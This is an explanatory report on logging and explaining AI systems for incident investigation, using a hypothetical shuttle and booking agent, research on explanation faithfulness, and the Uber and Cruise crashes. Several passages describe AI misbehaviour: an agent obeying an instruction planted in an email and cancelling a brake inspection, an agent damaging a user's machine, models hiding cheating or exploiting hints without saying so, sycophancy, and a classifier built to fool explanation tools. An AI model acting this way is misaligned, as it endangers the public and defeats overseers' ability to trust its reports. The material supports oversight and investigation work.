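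Choosing the trigger is difficult because the detector cannot trigger a recording of a person it has missed, so something else must. Recording whenever the scanner causes hard braking for an object not on the detector's list would have captured the umbrella incident. It would not capture a case where the pedestrian jumped back before the scanner reacted, or where the scanner missed the pedestrian as well. Contact sensors, complaints from the public and a button for the remote supervisor would cover some of these cases.

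Random samples of ordinary driving are a further safeguard, because they are kept whether or not a problem is detected. But they are a slow way to find rare failures. If the developer kept a random 1 per cent of operating time, the sample would contain on average about one of the year's 91 misses.

For this shuttle, a sensible design would therefore record the object lists and the detector's input images continuously, and keep raw sensor data around triggers and in random samples. The continuous recording also fits EASA's requirement to record for as long as the system operates.

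### Retention and privacy

CEN's draft bases how long logs must be kept on the kind of harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This may take days or weeks after a collision, but it could take years if a system overlooks tumours in scans. If shuttle 12 overwrites its raw data every evening and the woman complains the next morning, only the triggered recording will be left.

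Organisations often overestimate what they keep. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who leads work on complex incidents at the security company LevelBlue, says that companies have many times taken three days to discover that they could not find the logs she wanted or had never stored them. Her firm sells incident response, and her examples come from office computing, where employees use AI tools without approval, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in vehicles. The town could still check its own records with little effort by picking a shuttle and a minute from last month and seeing whether its staff can reconstruct what happened.

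Privacy is a reason to record less. The shuttles' cameras film everyone on the route, and nearly all of these people will never be part of an incident. ISO/IEC's draft requires organisations to document their privacy constraints and allows them to limit what they collect or remove identifying details. Blurring every face would protect passers-by, but if the detector relies partly on faces to recognise people, it could produce a different result on the blurred image. The town might keep original images for a short time under strict access controls, keep them longer only for incidents, and use blurred copies for statistics.

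### Why the same input may not give the same output

Even a perfect copy of the input may not reproduce what the system did, partly because rounding errors depend on the order of calculations. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many neural networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between runs or chip models. The effect on a detector is normally tiny, but it could move a pedestrian's score from 0.5001 to 0.4999, below a detection threshold of 0.5.

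What the system has stored from earlier inputs also matters. The shuttle's software might report a pedestrian only after three detections in a row, so a single image would be only part of the input. If the computer was overloaded and skipped a frame, a test on an idle computer will not repeat the same steps. Other systems, such as language models, use randomness deliberately. Language models commonly choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question may get a different answer.

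Developers can reduce these differences by recording the random seed (the number that determines the sequence of random draws), the versions of mathematical libraries, the type of processor and the contents of the system's memory. They can sometimes force the processor to add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually slows the computation. They still need to save the original output. Without it, investigators who replay the umbrella incident and obtain a score of 0.51 would not know whether the detector had scored her differently on the day or other software had discarded a valid detection.

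### Making later changes visible

The organisation that keeps the log may have reasons to alter it after an accident. A hash chain makes alterations visible. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different string, and for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same string. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the one before:

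h(n) = H(e(n), h(n−1))

Here *e(n)* is the content of entry *n*, *h(n−1)* is the stored hash of the previous entry, *H* is the hash function and *h(n)* is the new hash. The hashes in the example below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 14:02:07.1, possible person, score 0.31 | 5f20 | 9c1e |
| 102 | 14:02:07.4, scanner applies brakes | 9c1e | 47ab |
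| 103 | 14:02:08.2, shuttle stationary | 47ab | d052 |

Suppose an employee later changes the score in entry 101 to 0.03. The entry's hash is no longer 9c1e, so it does not match the value stored in entry 102. The employee can hide the mismatch by recalculating entry 102 and every later entry, which a computer can do quickly. The altered chain is consistent, but it ends in a different hash. If the regulator received the original final hash, d052, at midnight, anyone can compare the two and see that somebody has changed the log.

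A hash chain protects a log from undetected tampering only if an independent party holds the latest hash. If the developer keeps the only copy of that hash, it can rewrite the whole chain undetected. Anyone with access to the log can rewrite or delete entries made since the last hash was deposited with the independent party, so hourly deposits leave less room for tampering than daily ones.

A hash chain does not show that the entries were true or complete. If the camera's clock was two minutes slow, the chain preserves the wrong time. If someone disconnects the recorder or filters the data before it enters the chain, the remaining entries will still match. Numbering the entries and writing them at fixed intervals helps, because a gap then shows that something is missing, though not what it was.

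The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes a framework that combines hash chains, digital signatures, and deposits in public append-only logs. Its founder says in a press release that people affected by AI decisions need "mathematical proof" instead of logs they must trust. The framework can prove that nobody has altered a signed entry since it was deposited, but people still have to trust the sensors and whoever decided what to log.

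Hash chains also make it harder to protect privacy, because deleting a passer-by's image would break the chain. VeritasChain addresses this with crypto-shredding, in which the operator encrypts the personal data and later destroys the key. The data stays in the chain but can no longer be read, and the hashes still match.

### What to add for AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a calendar or a command line. Suppose the town uses one to answer passengers' emails and manage workshop bookings, and one Monday it cancels the brake inspection for shuttle 17. The calendar shows that the agent's account made the change, but investigators need several more kinds of record to find out why the agent made it.

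| Record | Question about the cancelled inspection |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the user's request | Had someone asked the agent to free up workshop time? |
| Text from emails, web pages and tools, as the model received it | Did an email contain an instruction to cancel? |
| Each tool call, with its details and result | Which booking did the agent try to cancel, and what did the calendar return? |
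| Permissions in force | Why could an agent that answers emails cancel a safety inspection? |
| Identity of the agent and of whoever started it | Which copy of the agent acted, and for whom? |
| Written reasoning | What steps did the model write out before it acted? |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes most of these items. It adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace human error to the conditions that led to it. It divides the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. In the workshop example,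 software that fails to screen incoming emails is a system factor, the malicious email is a contextual factor, and treating the email as an order is a cognitive error. To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools.

The log must preserve the input the model actually received. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, assembles its inputs and passes its requests to tools. Ezell and colleagues describe a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding does not show it all the error messages. If the log held only the full messages, the agent would appear to have overlooked some of them. Logging the shortened text as well would reveal the fault in the scaffolding and show exactly what was lost.

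A tool may be temporarily unavailable, out of date or more powerful than the task requires, and its description may contain hidden instructions. The log should include the tool descriptions and permissions that applied when the agent acted, because owners can change tools and permissions at any time and a later check may not show what was in place.

When several agents share an account, the log needs to show which one acted. A typical log entry in ISO/IEC's draft already includes a source identifier, but "booking agent" is not specific enough if a town runs ten copies of that agent. Each copy needs its own identifier, along with a reference to the person or agent that gave it the task, so that investigators can follow an instruction from one agent to the next.

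An activity log that contains all of this may still be insufficient, because the cause may lie in the model's training. Ezell and colleagues point to OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes that looked beneficial individually had combined badly. Investigating such a cause requires training records and access to the model for experiments. If the town rents its agent's model from another company, it would need to arrange access to both in the contract.

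A model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, can show how a malicious email changed its plan, but it can also be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour. Chains of thought and browsing histories may also contain private information, so voluntary public databases of AI incidents usually lack them. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what an incident report should include from what developers and operators should retain and give to investigators on request.

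Their framework is a proposal, and incident analysis in AI safety "remains nascent" (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Investigators will probably find more items that should be logged, as ISO/IEC expect for AI systems generally.

Unlike the shuttle's detector, an agent with access to a command line may be able to change its own records. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the machine no longer worked. A log kept on that computer could have been lost. An agent's recorder should therefore run on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot use, and save each tool call before the tool carries it out.

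## Can an explanation made after an incident be relied on?

After an incident, investigators usually want to know what happened, which inputs changed the system's output, and why the developer built a system that allowed the incident. These questions need different evidence, so an explanation can be reliable for one and useless for another.

Suppose the log of the umbrella incident shows that the detector scored the woman 0.31, below the reporting threshold of 0.5, and that the laser scanner then stopped the shuttle. The log is enough to establish what happened. To find out which inputs kept the score low, an investigator has to experiment on the model, which is possible only if the developer saved the exact image and version of the network. To find out why the system was designed this way, the investigator has to ask the people who chose the training images, set the threshold and decided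 that the tests did not need umbrellas.

Explanation software mostly shows how a model's inputs affected its output. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that such methods describe how a model produced an output but do not justify it. Suppose a method shows that the detector gives great weight to the outline of a head. The detector does so because that weighting worked on the training images, which people selected. To find out whether the selection was reasonable, investigators have to question the developers and read their development records.

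### Replay with altered inputs

The most direct way to find out whether an input affected the model's output is to change it and run the model again. The investigator first replays the recorded image to confirm that the model still gives a score of 0.31 (an invented figure), then changes one thing at a time.

| Image given to the detector | Score |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.31 |
| Black umbrella recoloured yellow | 0.35 |
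| Raindrops removed from the lens | 0.44 |
| Umbrella raised so that her head shows | 0.79 |
| Umbrella removed | 0.86 |

The colour hardly affects detection and the rain affects it a little, but the detector apparently depends on the head being visible. This is a finding about cause and effect within the model, and anyone with the same files can check it.

Replay has limits. To remove the umbrella, someone has to paint in whatever was behind it, and the retouching may itself affect the score. The investigator can check for this by retouching an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture. Replay also keeps everything else the same, so it shows that the detector would have reported the woman but not what would have happened next. If the shuttle had slowed two seconds earlier, she might have kept walking instead of stopping. Predicting the outcome takes a simulation and an assumption about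 her behaviour.

A counterfactual explanation automates the search for a change that matters. For a recorded input *x* and a model that gives it the score *f(x)*, the software looks for a nearby input *x′* that would have changed the outcome:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.5

Here *d* measures how different the two inputs are, and the choice of measure affects the answer. Adding up the sizes of the changes favours altering a few features, while adding up their squares favours small changes to many. For images, the nearest input that changes the outcome is often an adversarial example, which is the original plus a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. It reveals a weakness in the model but provides little information about umbrellas, so the search needs to be restricted to plausible changes.

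Several counterfactuals are usually true of the same incident. The detector would have reported the woman if she had not been carrying her umbrella, or if the threshold had been 0.3. The developer chose the threshold, so it may prefer to mention only the umbrella. McDermid and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people's values influence which explanation they give. A useful incident report would therefore list every change the investigator tried.

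### Saliency maps and Shapley values

A basic saliency map shows how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The brightness of pixel *i* in the map is the size of the derivative ∂f/∂x(i). The computation is fast, but it can miss features that matter. If a pedestrian's head or legs alone are enough to bring the score to its maximum, a tiny change to either has no effect, and both appear dark in the map. Methods such as DeepLIFT avoid this problem by comparing the input with a reference, such as a completely black image.

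Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as players and the output as the winnings. Suppose a car with a learned braking system brakes hard on an empty bridge, and the van behind hits it. The system combines camera and radar data into a score and brakes if the score exceeds 0.55. An investigator reruns the system on the data from that moment with one or both sensors blanked out.

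| Sensor data supplied | Braking score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Camera only | 0.5 |
| Radar only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the camera to nothing raises the score by 0.4, and adding it to the radar raises it by 0.6. The average, 0.5, is the camera's Shapley value. The radar adds 0.2 on its own and 0.4 after the camera, so its value is 0.3. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8 from 0.1 to 0.9. With more inputs, the calculation averages each input's contribution over every possible order:

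φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)]

where *v* is the model's output when it receives only those inputs. The number of combinations doubles with every input, so a model with 25 inputs would need about 33.5 million runs. Software such as SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample.

Correcting either sensor could have prevented the braking, because neither alone reaches 0.55, so the camera's larger Shapley value does not show that the camera was mainly to blame or needs replacing. A second car could have the same explanation and need a different repair. Suppose it scores 0.1 with no sensor, 0.6 with the camera alone, 0.4 with the radar alone and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values are also 0.5 for the camera and 0.3 for the radar, but it would have braked on the camera data alone, so work on its radar would not have prevented the braking.

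The values also do not show that anything was wrong with either sensor. The camera may have recorded a real shadow and the radar a real reflection from a steel joint in the bridge. The values would be the same whether the design fault was a shortage of bridges in the training data, a threshold that was too low, or the lack of a rule that an obstacle must persist for several frames.

The values also depend on which input the investigator uses to represent "no radar". Replacing the blank signal with a recording of a clear road might raise the score with only the camera from 0.5 to 0.7. If the other three scores stay the same, the camera's value rises to 0.6 and the radar's falls to 0.2, although the incident is the same.

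### Tests of saliency maps and feature scores

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot depend on anything the network learned. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on random ones. Some popular methods produced nearly unchanged maps, while plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, which is a minimal requirement for faithfulness. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* contrasts this result with a later comparison in remote sensing that used other measures. Grad-CAM was again among the most reliable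 methods, but plain gradients did not stand out.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can deliberately make these two tools give misleading explanations. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single output, and SHAP both feed a system altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. The team built a classifier that based its decisions on race for real criminal justice records, but on a harmless feature for records it detected as altered. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless feature. An investigator who suspected this could compare the outputs for realistic records that differ only in race.

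Explanations can also be unreliable for models that were not designed to mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models that includes neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model would respond to a changed input. This does not mean that the methods always fail, but an investigator who wants to know the effect of a change should make the change and rerun the model.

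Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) gives three reasons, drawn from earlier research. The explanation may not capture causes, several quite different explanations may match the outputs equally well, and a slight change to the input may produce a very different explanation. The last problem is easy to check. If ten nearly identical video frames of the woman give ten different maps, none of the maps is much use as evidence.

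### Written reasoning in language models

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning reads like an explanation of the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether it is faithful. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer, and looked for cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, which is evidence that the hint influenced it. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint as an influence.

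*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

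Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. He used 498 questions and 41,832 runs, enough to ask every model each question once without a hint and once with each kind. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9 per cent when the hint appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5 per cent when it suggested that the model had already given a particular answer. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgement rate better than model size did.

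Reasoning models therefore do not always have rates as low as those of 2025, but nobody can assume a high rate for a model without testing it, and newer models may differ from all of these. The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had three automated classifiers judge the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore not be real, though the gap between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent is much wider than the differences between classifiers.

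Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Whatever the reason, an operator who stores only the final answers will lose most of the acknowledgements.

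In these experiments, the researchers detected the hint's influence by running the question with and without it. An investigator can do the same with the town's agent, which cancelled a brake inspection after receiving a malicious email. If the agent cancels the inspection in 71 of 100 reruns with the email and in 3 of 100 without it, the email clearly made a difference, regardless of the reasons the agent gave.

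Written reasoning can still provide leads. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that it may be useful for monitoring even when it is not a faithful account. If the agent wrote that it was cancelling the inspection because of an instruction in an email, the investigator would know where to look first. But the email could still have influenced the agent if the reasoning did not mention it. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An investigator who knew only the first figure would be far too confident that an unmentioned influence had played no part.

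### Explanations in a hospital model's safety case

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Yan Jia and colleagues tried to use explanations as safety evidence before deployment. Their network predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. Doctors may have to put the breathing tube back urgently if they remove it too early, and leaving it in too long increases the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction be timely.

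The team chose a convolutional neural network because it distinguished the two groups of patients best. It scored 0.923, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which is much easier to interpret, scored 0.827. The team then used three explanation methods to support different claims.

| Method | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Effect of individual training patients on one wrong prediction |
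| DeepLIFT | The model uses clinically valid associations | Ranking of the features by importance |
| Counterfactual examples | The model is robust | Changes needed to reverse one prediction |

The influence functions helped to decide whether the training data should include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. The team trained one network without these patients and one with them, and picked at random a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that the patient still needed ventilation. To see what had misled the other network, the team estimated how the error for test patient *t* would change if training patient *z* counted for slightly more:

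influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

*L* is the error that training tries to reduce, ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive result means *z* made the prediction for *t* worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had needed the tube again, and the team excluded the whole group. This is modest evidence because it concerns one test patient, and three out of 15 is striking only if such patients made up much less than a fifth of the training data.

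The clinicians could judge DeepLIFT's ranking of the features, averaged over the data set. The top five were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. These agreed well with clinical expectations and published evidence, while ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking supports the claim that the network has not learned something absurd. It is weaker evidence about an individual prediction, because the network could have relied on the wrong features for one patient even if the average looks reasonable.

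For the robustness claim, the software generated three altered versions of the record of a 78-year-old woman. The network had scored her 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The altered versions scored 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36, and each differed from the original in at least five features. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for this patient, but say that showing it for the model would require many more patients. Even for this patient, a search designed to find varied examples may have missed a smaller change that would also have brought the score below 0.5.

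A counterfactual can easily look like medical advice. In all three altered records, the woman had completed a spontaneous breathing trial. Entering a successful trial in her record would change the prediction without making her any more able to breathe. The team therefore presents such examples as prompts for a clinician's own judgement.

They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation method. An explanation produced afterwards only approximates the model, and the team cites Cynthia Rudin's remark that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the model completely could replace it. Even with an explanation of what the model does, a clinician still has to judge whether that is acceptable. The team did not develop the parts of the safety argument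 on data quality and software correctness, and noted that deployment would often also require clinical trials.

### Choosing an explanation for its audience

McDermid and colleagues compared two networks on the same clinical problem. One was 86.5 per cent accurate and the other 87.1 per cent, a difference of about one patient across 231 test admissions. DeepLIFT gave age and gender almost no importance in the first network and noticeably more in the second. A regulator could not have learned this from the accuracy figures and would have good reason to ask about it. The first network is not necessarily fairer, however, because other features can stand in for age or gender.

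Like EASA, McDermid and colleagues match explanations to audiences, but they also consider each audience's purpose. They list six purposes: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. A patient who wants to challenge a decision needs an account of that decision. Accident investigators may also need an account of the whole model, because they have to explain the accident and recommend changes to prevent others.

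Ward and Habli turn this into an argument that a developer can include in a safety case. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three claims support this: the method explains the right thing and is faithful enough, the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, and its format makes sense to them. For the umbrella incident, a saliency map might arrive in time and be easy to read but still fail the first of these three claims, because the investigator needs to know the effect of hiding the woman's head.

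Ward and Habli's example is a system from Google's DeepMind for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. The internal workings of both networks remain unexplained, but clinicians can check the map, which is also part of their normal work. If the system later makes a mistake, a stored copy of the map would help investigators tell which network went wrong. They had not yet tried the pattern with practitioners. Habli also co-wrote both ventilator papers, so the three papers are not independent endorsements of using explanations this way.

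*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, by the independent researcher Robert Gigiu, proposes adding explanations to the safety documents at five points: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release. In his simulated example, a model that warns of sepsis relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records the danger of missing unusual cases, and the developers retrain the model and repeat the analysis. After release, the team watches for changes in each feature's importance.

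Gigiu calls such evidence "corroborative rather than conclusive" and recommends reporting how stable the explanations are. He has not tested the framework in a working NHS service, so the example shows where the paperwork would go but not whether patients would be safer. He also includes summaries of a language model's chain of thought as possible evidence. Given the rates that Young found, a hospital would first have to test how often that model's reasoning leaves out what influenced it.

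### Assurance without explanation

Some researchers think that good test results make explanations unnecessary. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that thorough validation is a more direct way to achieve what people hope to get from explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, if the shuttle's detector really misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 4,000, being able to explain its outputs does not make people crossing the road any safer.

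Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, say in the French white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a precise and correct explanation could give a certification authority confidence. However, they say that nobody can guarantee to produce one and that concrete methods for proving one correct are lacking. They leave open how far certification needs explanations at all. They think that a driver or pilot who has to take over suddenly does not need to understand the model's internal logic, and that trying to could even slow them down. That person needs to know what the system does, where its limits are and what to do next.

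The argument for relying on tests is strongest when the test conditions match those in service, and explanations can help reveal when they do not. Delseny and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If every test photograph of a wolf also contains snow, the classifier will pass. A saliency map that highlights the snow gives the developer a reason to test the classifier on photographs of wolves on grass. It seems right that the new test then provides the evidence and the map is no longer needed, but without the map the developer might not have thought of the test.

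After an incident, the existing tests cannot show what went wrong, because the system passed them and still failed. Delseny and colleagues say that the investigation must then find the root cause and a way to fix it, and that an explanation is useful if it also helps to establish how far the failure extends. The shuttle replay suggests that the detector has trouble with people whose heads are hidden, which would include people under hoods or behind parcels. If 1 pedestrian in 200 has a hidden head and the detector misses 1 in 10 of them, it misses 1 in 2,000 of all pedestrians for this reason alone, which is twice the rate the safety case allows.

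The developer can check both figures with fresh recordings, and should test the repair on different ones. A retrained detector that scores the woman 0.9 on the original image may only have learned that image. If it also detects people under umbrellas, hoods and parcels in recordings it was not trained on, those results can go into the safety case, even if the explanation that prompted the tests turns out to be wrong.

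## What did records contribute to investigations of real incidents?

Investigators of automated-vehicle crashes have used recorded data to reconstruct what the software did, sometimes to within a tenth of a second. They learned less from the data about what people saw, knew or intended. In some cases the company already had a record of the problem, but nobody had looked at it in time.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

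On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign blame.

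Uber gave the investigators data on the whole trip, including the driving system's classifications, predictions and planned actions, video of the road and of the operator, and everything that had appeared on the operator's tablet. The Volvo's own modules had separately stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the investigators checked that the two sets agreed. They used the driving system's data to build a timeline of how the system had interpreted the woman.

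| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
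| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected her in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it erased her tracking history, so it could not use her earlier positions to determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from marked crossings.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than the designers allowed. Worried about false alarms, they had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, during which the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, the collision was still unavoidable within the braking limit, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres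 an hour.

The records also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet and that her personal phone was in her bag. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. The video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

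Some of the recordings could have misled an investigator who relied on them alone. In the road-facing video, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, which suggests no driver could have seen her much earlier. Four nights later, police drove the same car towards an officer standing near the spot in similar clothes with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

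The investigators could not determine why the woman crossed when she did. She may not have seen the car, may have misjudged its speed, or may have assumed it would brake. A slight communication delay also left it unclear whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and changed the design and its procedures before resuming the tests in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it could increase the braking force four times as fast. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere, but now left it on. Each car carried two operators again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several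 seconds.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the braking changes alone would have helped. If the old software had begun to brake at 1.2 seconds instead of pausing, the car would still have hit the woman at about 56 kilometres an hour, because the braking force could build up only slowly. If the force had built up faster to the same maximum, the car would have hit her at about 37. The system could have avoided her only by predicting her path sooner, so the change to tracking probably mattered most.

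Uber had no formal safety plan at the time of the crash, and apparently no written safety claim that the data could have contradicted.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running a commercial driverless taxi service when one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit the woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted.

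Exponent could explain why the car moved again because it had video, sensor data, the software's record of nearby objects, and the car's speed and steering. The software had tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her, but tracking became intermittent as she tumbled. Just before the Cruise car hit her, the laser sensors that supported collision detection detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact instead of a frontal one, and pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop.

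The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop after a side impact. An error in its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact. Fixing only the collision detector would have left the map error in place.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left of the car throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent thought that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her, but that an alert one would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

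The collision happened at about 9:29 p.m. Quinn Emanuel later reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to establish what the company knew and when.

| Time after the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| Within minutes | Cruise has a 14-second video that does not show the dragging |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | The full 45-second video is available, but no employee receives a notification |
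| 4 hours 54 minutes | Photographs from the scene are in the incident database |
| 6 hours 16 minutes | An engineer works out from other data that the car moved with the woman underneath, and tells colleagues |
| 8 hours 59 minutes | Employees receive a link to the full video |

A contractor at the scene noticed blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car stopped, and photographed the trail. A supervisor or colleague told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel. The contractor believed this was to protect the woman's privacy.

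Before Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's representatives played the full video, or tried to, and waited for questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and the representatives did not mention the dragging. Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and Cruise's attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to mislead them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

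The car's behaviour is much better documented than that of the people involved. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the department. The incident database recorded which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation also did not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions, although General Motors was a client of the firm alongside Cruise.

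On the day after the collision, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. The injury was the company's first to a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles, and Vogt reportedly called it an "edge case". Cruise later recalled its cars to change how the software responds after a collision, and said an updated car would have stayed stationary on 2 October.

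### Benavides v. Tesla

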